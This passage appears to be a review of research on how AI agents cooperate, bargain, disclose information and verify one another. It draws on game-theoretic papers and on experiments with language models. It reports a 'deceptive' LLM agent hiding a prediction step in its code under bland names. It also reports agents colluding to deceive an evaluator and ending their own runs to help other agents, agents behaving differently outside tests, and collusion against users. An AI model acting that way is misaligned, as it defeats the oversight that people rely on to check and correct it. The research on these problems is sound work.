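Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code. It still got 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names with random strings. Models were less accurate on programs that use random numbers.

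This test doesn't measure whether a model can tell which programs are exploitable, which an agent would need to know. Tit for tat and a program that always cooperates both earn the answer "yes", since neither defects against a cooperator, but only the second can be exploited. A model could get every question right without being able to tell them apart.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players over ten stages. At each stage, each side wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one. The two programs then played ten rounds, during which they could read each other's current code. The researchers gave the model one of three goals: maximise its score, do so as cooperatively as possible, or do so with deception where this helped. They repeated each pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as above,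 and in the Coin Game.

All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs grew simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

The programs relied on reading their opponent's code mostly in the first stage. Because each match lasted ten rounds, they could respond to their opponent's moves instead. The experiment therefore shows that language models can write sensible reciprocal programs, but it provides little evidence about whether code reading can produce cooperation in a single encounter, the case Tennenholtz's theory addresses.

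The same difficulty affects a smaller test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies, which could make cooperation less fragile. Two independently written programs played 20 rounds in each of ten runs and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. But the prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from recognising similar code.

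Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which types of agent would spread if those with above-average scores became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. The researchers call these results approximate program equilibria, but they use the term loosely, because they compared only three sets of instructions and didn't search for a program that could beat the ones they found.

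One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. It told the programmer, the same model in a second role, to keep any mention of simulation out of the code and to add a comment describing the method as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program had no such comment, but it included the prediction step under bland names. A careful reader could still find that step, since the program has to contain the instructions it follows. Such tricks would be easier to miss in longer programs.

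### Rules written in ordinary language

Glass replaces code with short documents. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a dictator either splits 60 equally with a recipient or takes it all. Each player's strategy is a document that says when to share, and the decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires.

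The tournament had nine strategies totaling about 500 words. Each one played dictator to all nine, including itself, which makes 81 decisions. Glass scored an amount v as ln(1 + v), so that extra money matters less to a player that already has some. Receiving 30 is worth 3.43 and receiving 60 is worth 4.11. A dictator that shares 30 of the 60 therefore gives up 0.68, while the recipient gains 3.43. The table shows five of the nine strategies.

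| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | if the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | with cooperative strategies, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | if the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

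*The counts include each strategy's decision about itself.*

The conditional sharers did best. Selfish kept the whole sum every time it was dictator, but only Generous shared with it. When two other models repeated the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, so the result doesn't depend much on which model interprets the texts.

The outcome depends on how the model resolves circular rules. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each copy shares if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. The proof-based and simulation-based programs settle this in their code, but Mirror leaves it to the model interpreting the rule, which chose sharing. In the one decision that Glass reproduces in full, the model reasoned that Mirror resembles tit for tat and is therefore cooperative in spirit. A model that read the rule less charitably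 could have both players take.

Two strategies that both reward cooperation and punish selfishness also came into conflict. Generous shares with everyone, which rewards selfish players, so Cooperation coalition takes from it. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition take from each other. Each could read the other's rule perfectly, but this only exposed the conflict and did not resolve it.

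As in Tennenholtz's theory, bad outcomes remain possible. If everyone else is selfish, a player gains nothing by adopting another strategy. Glass argues that a player who doesn't know which strategies it will meet should still avoid Selfish, because Cooperation coalition did at least as well against every strategy in the tournament and better against some. This argument holds only for a given set of strategies, since someone could always write a document that shares with Selfish and nobody else.

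The results also depend on the scoring formula. Scored in plain money, the same 81 decisions give Selfish 570 and Mirror 540. Cooperation coalition still beats both with 660, but largely because it takes so often. Sharing 60 equally creates no extra money, so mutual sharing makes the players better off only if each values the first 30 more than the second 30. That is plausible for people, but less so for firms that value money roughly in proportion to its amount. To benefit from cooperating, such firms would need a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation raises the total.

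The largest assumption is that agents follow their text. Glass acknowledges that his strategies are "legible with certainty". In the tournament this is true by design, because the model takes each decision directly from the dictator's document and there is no separate agent that could act differently. In a real market, a firm could publish Mirror's text but deploy an agent that takes whenever it can. Its partners would have to inspect the agent itself, or have some other reason to believe that it follows the published rule.

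## How much transparency is enough, and when does it do harm?

Few firms will let a rival read their agent's code. Agents usually have more limited information about each other, such as which company built the other agent or how it behaved in a test. Recent theory suggests that even this limited information can support cooperation, but also that more transparency can leave some parties worse off.

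### Cooperating with similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two agents decide. Each firm gives its agent a threshold. The agent cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold and defects otherwise.

In the main example, the true difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds. Each agent sees this gap plus its own random error, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and defects if the total is above its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so neither agent ever sees a number above 1 and both always cooperate. If B lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. B's agent then defects in 20% of encounters, but A's agent also defects in 10%, because the number it sees is now sometimes above 1.

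The table shows what B gets when A's threshold stays at 1. The payoffs are the same as in the forecast example, except that Oesterheld and colleagues use 4 instead of 5 for defecting alone.

| B's threshold | A's agent cooperates | B's agent cooperates | B's average if defecting alone pays 4 | B's average if it pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **0.9** | 90% | 80% | 2.90 | 3.08 |
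| **0.75** | 75% | 50% | 2.75 | 3.13 |
| **0.5** | 50% | 0% | 2.50 | 3.00 |

With a payoff of 4, B loses by lowering its threshold, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. With a payoff of 5, B gains by defecting occasionally, and the highest threshold both firms will keep is two thirds. Each agent then cooperates two thirds of the time, and each firm averages 2.56. Smaller errors don't change this, because B can make a smaller cut to its threshold to match. Permanent defection, with both thresholds at 0 or below, also remains an equilibrium.

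Unlike reading code, a similarity measure can help the firms choose between equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under three conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both firms the same payoff. If A were getting less than B, A could copy B's policy and do better. The game must treat the players alike, each action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other does, and no policy can look more similar to an agent's policy than an exact copy. The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game does not meet the first two conditions.

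Without these conditions, lopsided deals can again be equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues take any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to, and construct a similarity measure that makes that outcome an equilibrium. This works even if the measure reports only "similar" or "different". Whoever designs the measure can therefore decide who benefits, and firms would have to bargain over the design.

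They also tested whether neural networks can learn such policies, using a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks took turns learning to do their best against each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. The researchers then trained each network first to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully before they were trained against each other, but partly unlearned this afterwards. The researchers warn that practice against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise a trained opponent that will defect.

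### Do language models trust a similarity score?

In this model, the firms choose thresholds before the agents meet, so lowering B's threshold causes A's agent to defect more often. But once an agent has received its score, nothing it does can change the score or the other agent's choice. Under causal decision theory, which is based only on an action's effects, the agent should defect even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what an action is evidence for, so the agent should cooperate with a copy, because if it cooperates, it can expect the copy to do the same. Philosophers have argued over such cases since Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1969.

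Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and never at 100%.

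The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperating models acted for their own benefit, not out of concern for the other player. They often read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they differed on what the other player would do otherwise. In our forecast game, a model that expects defection in the remaining cases should cooperate when the score is above 33%. A model that expects the opposite of its own move in those cases should cooperate only when the score is above 71%. Two agents could therefore accept the same score and act differently.

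### Sharing secrets only with a partner that is bound to use them well

A similarity score reveals something about how an agent decides, but not about its private information. In the patent dispute, B offers only 2 if it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A's case is strong. If the case is strong, A refuses and sues.

A could avoid the lawsuit by showing B its files. But suppose the files also reveal a flaw in A's product that B could exploit, gaining 1 while A loses 3. After seeing the files, B would offer a settlement of 6 and exploit the flaw, leaving A with 3 instead of the 6 it expects from court. A therefore keeps the files private, and the lawsuit goes ahead.

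*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could prevent a war with another country by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. The paper's solution is a program that discloses information only to partners whose programs are bound to use it in an agreed way.

In the patent dispute, A's program would open the files only to a program that is bound to pay 8 for a strong case and 2 for a weak one, and not to exploit the flaw. If A's case is strong, A then gets 8 instead of 6, and B gets 2 instead of 0. If A's case is weak, A still gets 2. Neither side does worse, and B's average rises from 5.6 to 6.2.

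DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs, including all efficient ones, as long as each player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it. The players don't need an incentive to report honestly, because disclosure in this model is verifiable, so an agent can only reveal the truth or stay silent. If one player submits a different program, the others punish it without revealing their private information to it, since the punishment may work only while that player remains uncertain.

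These rules could become circular, with each program waiting to see whether the other will disclose. The programs in the basic version avoid this by checking for particular partner programs, which makes them as fragile as the copy-based program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A second version extends Oesterheld's simulation-based program and can get as close as desired to the same equilibria.

This approach still leaves a bargaining problem, because B could be bound to pay 7 instead of 8 and a strong A would still prefer that to court. The players in the model also have a common prior. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that current systems lacked the abilities their model requires. In *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists methods for conditionally revealing and verifying private information among the work it wants to fund.

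### Varying how much programs know

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat transparency as something a designer can increase or reduce. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be.

The experiment uses eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperates, and one always defects. Another is a proof-based program like those in the previous section, and its mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The remaining four are a tit-for-tat program and three that respond to their opponents in other ways. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and its partner scores −1.

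A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with under full information. Duclaux and colleagues call the required probability the caution level. With full information, the proof-based program cooperates with three of the eight programs: itself, the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat program. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to its opponent being a copy of itself, 0.3 to the unconditional cooperator and 0.2 to the unconditional defector. The first two add up to 0.8, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

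The researchers varied three things:

- **Transparency** ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It measures the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. At 0 the belief doesn't depend on the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly.
- **Caution** took nine values from 0 to 1.
- **The type of signal** was either behavioural, based on how often two programs act differently against the same opponents, or syntactic, based on how much their code differs.

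They calculated the equilibria for each combination. They also simulated populations that started with random shares of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

At each caution level from 0.5 upwards, cooperation rose with transparency in a single jump. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution level of 0.5, the jump came at 0.14 with behavioural signals and 0.07 with syntactic ones. At a caution level of 1, it came only with full transparency. Averaged over the six caution levels from 0.5 to 1, cooperation with behavioural signals therefore rose in steps of one sixth, with small exceptions at low transparency, where some populations cycled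 between programs without settling.

At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no simulated population ended there. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose the proof-based program with a probability of at least one ninth. This program helps sustain cooperation because other programs can't exploit it, whereas defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators.

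The sharpness of the jump depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which concerns how long certain proofs must be and determines the outcome for two pairs of programs. The main results assume one answer. Under the other, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Developers also can't use the transparency values to decide how much to reveal, because a value of 0.48 describes uncertainty about which of eight short programs the opponent is, and this has no obvious equivalent for a large neural network. In addition, all the programs in a run have the same caution level, while real firms would each choose their own.

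In the same paper, Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that is easier to apply. If each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as without any transparency. For example, A may learn who built B's agent, but if B can change the agent's instructions without A noticing, A's agent cannot respond to the change. Information supports cooperation only if it depends on how the other agent will act in the current encounter.

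### What an agent loses by being seen

Transparency can also move money from one party to another without preventing any conflict. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A has a strong patent case. B then offers 6, and A accepts whether its case is strong or weak. If B could see A's files, it would still pay 6 for a strong case but only 2 for a weak one. A wouldn't sue with or without the disclosure, so opening the files only transfers 4 from A to B when A's case is weak. If B instead puts the chance at 0.3, opening the files does prevent lawsuits, provided that it exposes nothing else B could exploit.

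An agent that reveals the lowest offer it will accept can expect to be offered no more than that. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some of the language-model buyers overpaid after revealing their budgets.

A right to stay silent may not protect a party with something to hide. If firms with strong cases always open their files, others will assume that a firm with closed files has a weak case. Economists call this unravelling, and DiGiovanni and Clifton note that it can fail when disclosure is costly or when others are unsure whether a party can prove anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, under its assumptions, a party that chooses what evidence to show can do almost as well as if it had committed in advance to the best possible disclosure rule. But the theorem covers nearly every achievable pair of payoffs, so that party does badly in some equilibria.

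When only one side can see the other, that side often gains. In the threat game from the section on beliefs, A's committed agent makes no threat if it thinks B is equally likely to pay or refuse. If it can read B's code, it can check whether B's agent would pay and threaten only if so, in which case B loses 2.

Letting B's agent read A's code as well would expose bluffs, because B's agent could see whether A's agent was committed to carrying out its threat. But it would also make genuine threats more effective, because B's agent would know that refusing was worse than paying and would therefore pay. B is safe only if A's agent can see from the code of B's agent that it will refuse all such demands, because A's agent then has no reason to threaten it. So transparency hurts an agent that gives in to threats but helps one that can't, which gives developers a reason to make their agents rigid.

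### Racing to commit

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a developer choosing between a flexible and a stubborn agent gains by moving first. If it visibly deploys a stubborn agent, the other developer does best with a flexible one, so the first gets its preferred format. But if both deploy stubborn agents before seeing each other's choice, both get a payoff of 0.

This is a commitment race, in which each party hurries to commit before the others do. Daniel Kokotajlo described the problem in a post that *Boomerang* credits. Hurrying is risky even for the winner, because committing early means committing with less information. A's agent might commit to Bach before learning that B can't use that format.

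*Boomerang* proposes a mandatory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and its choice can depend on what the others have decided. If A's agent has announced Bach and B's has announced Stravinsky, they can see the clash while they can still withdraw. *Boomerang* predicts that the protocol would prevent only some failures. A delay alone could just postpone the race, since each agent would still want the other to withdraw first. It also wouldn't help against an agent that binds itself outside the protocol.

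Agents could also give up options gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which neither side wants to scrap most of its warheads before the other has started. The two sides take turns making small steps, each verifying the other's step before taking its own, and neither gains by stopping at any point. Software developers could do this by taking turns to add lines of code that rule out certain actions. A suitable sequence doesn't always exist, and finding out whether it does can take too much computation to be practical. But cooperation is always attainable in this model if the agents can also rule out acting at random.

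### Collusion and human oversight

In Duclaux and colleagues' experiment, mutual cooperation represents collusion. Some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another's work and report problems. If each agent is tempted to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the people relying on them want them to defect by reporting. In that case, the jump in cooperation at higher transparency is a failure of oversight.

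The experiment didn't use language models, but there is some evidence of unwanted cooperation among real agents. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to those reports, the agents worked together to deceive the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The incident doesn't show that transparency between the agents caused their cooperation, because nobody varied how much they knew about each other.

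Similarity can have the same effect in markets. If rival sellers choose from the same few leading models, each seller's agent may expect the others to price as it does, and keep its price high without exchanging a message. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. They add that similar agents can also fail in the same way, which could destabilise financial markets. But cooperation in their experiments fell when a game had more than two players, so collusion may be less likely in a market with many sellers.

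These dangers come from what agents can see of each other. How much human overseers can see is a separate choice, though one decision can affect both. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend their money locally, each values the result at 30,000. If both spend it on global warming, each values the result at 40,000, but either would then gain by switching back to local spending. Suppose donors require the funds' AI systems to be open source so that the donors can check how their money is spent. The systems can then read each other's code, and each can give to global warming on condition that the other does too.

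Donors would welcome this result, but customers would not if the open-source agents were setting prices. A regulator could require confidential access to pricing agents instead of requiring them to be open source. It could then look for collusion without helping the agents inspect one another. Outsiders have the least protection when agents can inspect each other but overseers can't inspect them. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of safety methods should control how much agents can learn about one another. Designers can do this without limiting what they themselves can see.

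### What agents can verify in practice

As of 2026, agents have several ways to support claims about themselves, but none reveals everything that the theories above assume.

A digital signature can show which company or account an agent belongs to. This makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show how the agent will act. Even knowing the exact model isn't enough, because copies of one model can bargain very differently under different instructions, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' road-space experiment. Kundu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that models cooperate when they expect a partner to reach the same conclusion, rather than because it is the same model. (Standards for agent identity are a separate question.)

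Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence about which software is running. A secure chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the result, so a partner can check that the software is the version the firm described. The partner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the fingerprint must cover the agent's instructions as well as its model. The partner also has to make sure that only the attested software can act for the firm, or the firm could show it one agent and let another make the decisions. Attestation could make copy-based cooperation practical, since two agents can compare fingerprints without exchanging code. But any difference between two programs changes the fingerprint, and agents can't tell from a mismatch whether the other program would cooperate.

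Cryptographic proofs can keep more information secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that a particular model produced an answer without publishing the model's weights. In the patent dispute, A might be able to prove that its files contain an early design signed by a notary, without exposing the flaw in its product. The proof wouldn't show that the notary was honest. Many private facts, such as the strength of an army, also don't come in a form that software can check. And proving that a large model produced an answer takes far more computation than running the model.

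It is even harder to prove how an agent will behave in situations it hasn't faced. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer, to prove how their small programs act against each other. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language models, and some outcomes remain undecided. The researchers say the gap between these toy programs and large neural networks is a main obstacle to using the theory. They expect interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, to help.

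A track record may be the most practical evidence, but it covers only situations where someone observed the agent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can behave differently outside the test cases without the tester noticing. Tests therefore deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them from real encounters.

The developer may also choose which results to publish. Suppose an unreliable agent passes a test half the time. If its developer runs the test five times in private and reports only the best result, the developer has a 97% chance of being able to report a pass. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a general version of this problem, in which a sender publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and choose which results to show. The sender can't get the full benefit of committing to a public test if it could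 gain by reporting selectively and the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests it can run. An honest developer could therefore gain by letting someone else run the tests and publish all the results.

Stated reasoning is the easiest evidence to provide, and language models seem to give it too much weight. Kundu and colleagues had five models read another model's answers and explanations, then rate how similar it was to them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models' answers had little in common. When the researchers calculated similarity from the answers, the models almost always defected and achieved about 2% of the possible gains from cooperation. When the models rated similarity themselves, they achieved 62%. On a personality test, the models cooperated more after reading only each other's explanations than after reading only each other's answers.

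This extra cooperation raised average payoffs, but the similarity scores it relied on were a poor predictor of how a partner would act. GPT 5.4 mini received high similarity scores on most tests, even though it defected at every score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A partner that trusts such a score and cooperates gets the worst payoff in the game.

Better verification would not solve this problem, because a genuine score can still be irrelevant. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when these scores were high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified the scores as noise, but at a score of 100% one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time.

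## Can agents avoid the worst outcomes without agreeing on fairness or beliefs?

Two agents that can read each other's code may still make incompatible demands, and a threatener may still misjudge its target. Some researchers therefore look for ways to make these failures less harmful instead of trying to prevent them all.

### Surrogate goals

In the threat game from the section on beliefs, A's agent demands a payment of 2 from B and threatens to cut off a vital supply, which would cost B 10 and A 5. Suppose B's developer gives its agent the additional goal of stopping A from burning its own money. B's agent then treats A burning 5 as a loss of 10, although B itself would lose nothing. A's agent can now threaten to burn 5 rather than to cut off the supply.

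B's agent expects to lose as much by refusing the new threat as by refusing the old one, so it pays in the same cases as before. The only change is what happens when a threat fails.

| | A threatens the supply | A threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **B's agent pays** | A gains 2, B loses 2 | A gains 2, B loses 2 |
| **B's agent refuses and A's agent follows through** | A loses 5, B loses 10 | A loses 5, B loses 0 |

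According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the goal as a "honeypot" that should draw threats away from what the principal values.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares surrogate goals with other defences. An agent that never gives in to threats makes the threatener worse off, whereas a surrogate goal doesn't. B could also pay A to leave it alone, but to set the right price, B would have to estimate what A would otherwise do, which a surrogate goal doesn't require. But a surrogate goal doesn't protect B from extortion, since B's agent still pays whenever it would have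 paid before.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea. Several principals leave a game G to their representatives, which could be people or AI agents. The principals can also instruct them to play a changed game G*, with fewer options or different payoffs. Let Π(G) be the outcome the representatives would reach in G, and uᵢ the payoff to principal i. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every principal,

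uᵢ(Π(G*)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty.

uᵢ measures the principal's actual payoff, even if the representative has instructions to pursue something else. The condition has to hold however the original game would have ended, so a gain on average isn't enough.

The main example is the Demand Game. Countries A and B both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army.

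| | B arms and demands | B arms and refrains | B demands unarmed | B refrains unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A arms and demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A arms and refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both arm and demand, they fight a war that costs each of them 3. The countries can improve on this game as follows:

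1. Either armed option beats either unarmed one, whatever the other country does. Left to themselves, the representatives would therefore choose only between the two armed options.
2. The countries forbid their representatives to arm, which leaves the four outcomes at the bottom right of the table.
3. They also tell the representatives to treat an unarmed standoff, in which both demand the desert, as worth −3 to each country. It is really worth 1 to each. The countries could enforce this by paying the representatives according to the changed payoffs.
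4. The representatives now face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they should demand or refrain exactly as they would have done there.

| What would have happened with armies | Payoffs | What happens instead | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | both demand unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | only A demands, unarmed | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | only B demands, unarmed | 0, 2 |
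| Both refrain | 1, 1 | both refrain unarmed | 1, 1 |

If the original game would have led to war with probability w, each country gains 4w on average. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so w is 1/16 and the gain is 0.25. But the countries don't need to know or agree on w, because neither loses anything even if w is 0.

A treaty that gave each country 1 would also prevent war. But if each government expects the other to back down, each expects 2 from the original game and rejects the treaty. Neither has that reason to refuse the changed game, since a country whose rival would have backed down still gets 2. The governments also don't have to agree on what is fair, because the changed game leaves their bargaining positions as they were.

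*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to anyone choosing rules for other people's interactions. If one set of rules is a safe improvement on another, the designer can prefer it without predicting which equilibrium the participants will reach.

### What the argument needs

The representatives must play the changed game as they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they treat two games alike if the games differ only in the labels of their options and the units of their payoffs. To show that these assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives who look up every game in a book that lists each payoff structure only once.

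Real agents may respond to more than payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can matter, as when one option stands out as the obvious choice. Language models seem especially sensitive to these, since small changes in wording affected how much they gave away in the dictator game. A representative that knows war is impossible might also demand the desert more boldly, even if a standoff would reduce its pay.

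The two countries must also be able to verify each other's instructions. If A disarmed unconditionally, B could arm and get 5 while A got −5. Each country therefore tells its representative to play the changed game only if the other has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to arm and demand. A country that deviates then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can produce any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium, provided that the original game would give each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff.

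A representative's goals are harder to see than an army, so A could secretly tell its representative that an unarmed standoff is worth its true value of 1. Demanding is then better for A whatever B does. If B's representative expects this, it refrains because it still treats a standoff as worth −3, so A gets 2 and B gets 0. Likewise, if A suspects that B's agent only pretends to care about burned money, A will threaten the supply instead.

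*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the game. Agents can also avoid relying on hidden goals by playing a token game, in which they choose symbolic moves after committing to turn the result into real actions. They could write down their moves and reveal them at the same time.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to token games. In its version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, in which case it gets 0 and player 1 gets 8, but it would never choose this because swerving always gives it more.

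The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5. If player 1 wins the symbolic contest, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays it 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both symbolically refuse to swerve, a lottery between a real crash and both swerving gives each an average of −2 instead of −9. The differences between payoffs all halve, so the players have the same incentives as before. Because their goals stay the same, a clash must still leave them worse off, or they would have no reason to avoid it.

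In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. Such games may not resemble real negotiations, so the tests don't show how often firms could use these methods.

### Will threateners go along?

A surrogate goal works best if it leaves the threatener no better or worse off. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) explains why this is hard to arrange when only the threatener knows how much it would lose from each threat, for example in reputation.

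Suppose B's agent pays 75% of the time. If cutting off the supply costs A 5, the threat is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.25 to A, so A makes it. If A's customers would punish A for cutting off the supply, the cost might be 8. The threat is then worth −0.5, so A doesn't make it.

B's developer has to choose how much money A must burn without knowing which case it faces, and no single amount works for both. If the amount is 5, an A that fears its customers can now make a threat it would otherwise have avoided, and B will usually pay. If the amount is 8, an A with nothing to fear from its customers will threaten the supply as before, because that costs it only 5.

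Even when the costs match exactly, the threatener has no reason to prefer threatening the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving it one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. This could backfire if a threatener doesn't notice or understand the surrogate goal, because the agent would then refuse more of the threats that can hurt its principal.

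### Choosing among improvements

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of the Demand Game with a second kind of unarmed standoff, which lets A take the desert peacefully. Say this outcome is worth 2 to A and 0 to B. Both prefer it to war, but B prefers the first kind of standoff, which is worth 1 to each. If they insist on different standoffs, their instructions don't match. Both then arm and demand, as the conditional instructions above require, so an attempt to make conflict safer leads to certain war.

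Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other demands, as long as nobody can safely improve on it. B would then get 0 instead of −3 when the original game would have ended in war. But if A expects B to do this, A will demand the version it prefers. The developers of flexible and stubborn agents faced the same problem in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game.

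*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Its example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting, which takes place only if both choose the same slot.

| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
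| **A picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant expects the other to give way, A's insists on slot 1 and B's on slot 2, and there is no meeting. To limit the damage, each developer can wrap its assistant's default program in a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
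2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do together.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as their defaults would have done.

Here, both could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, which gives each side 1 instead of 0. If they propose different improvements, they are no worse off than before, because neither program punishes a mismatch.

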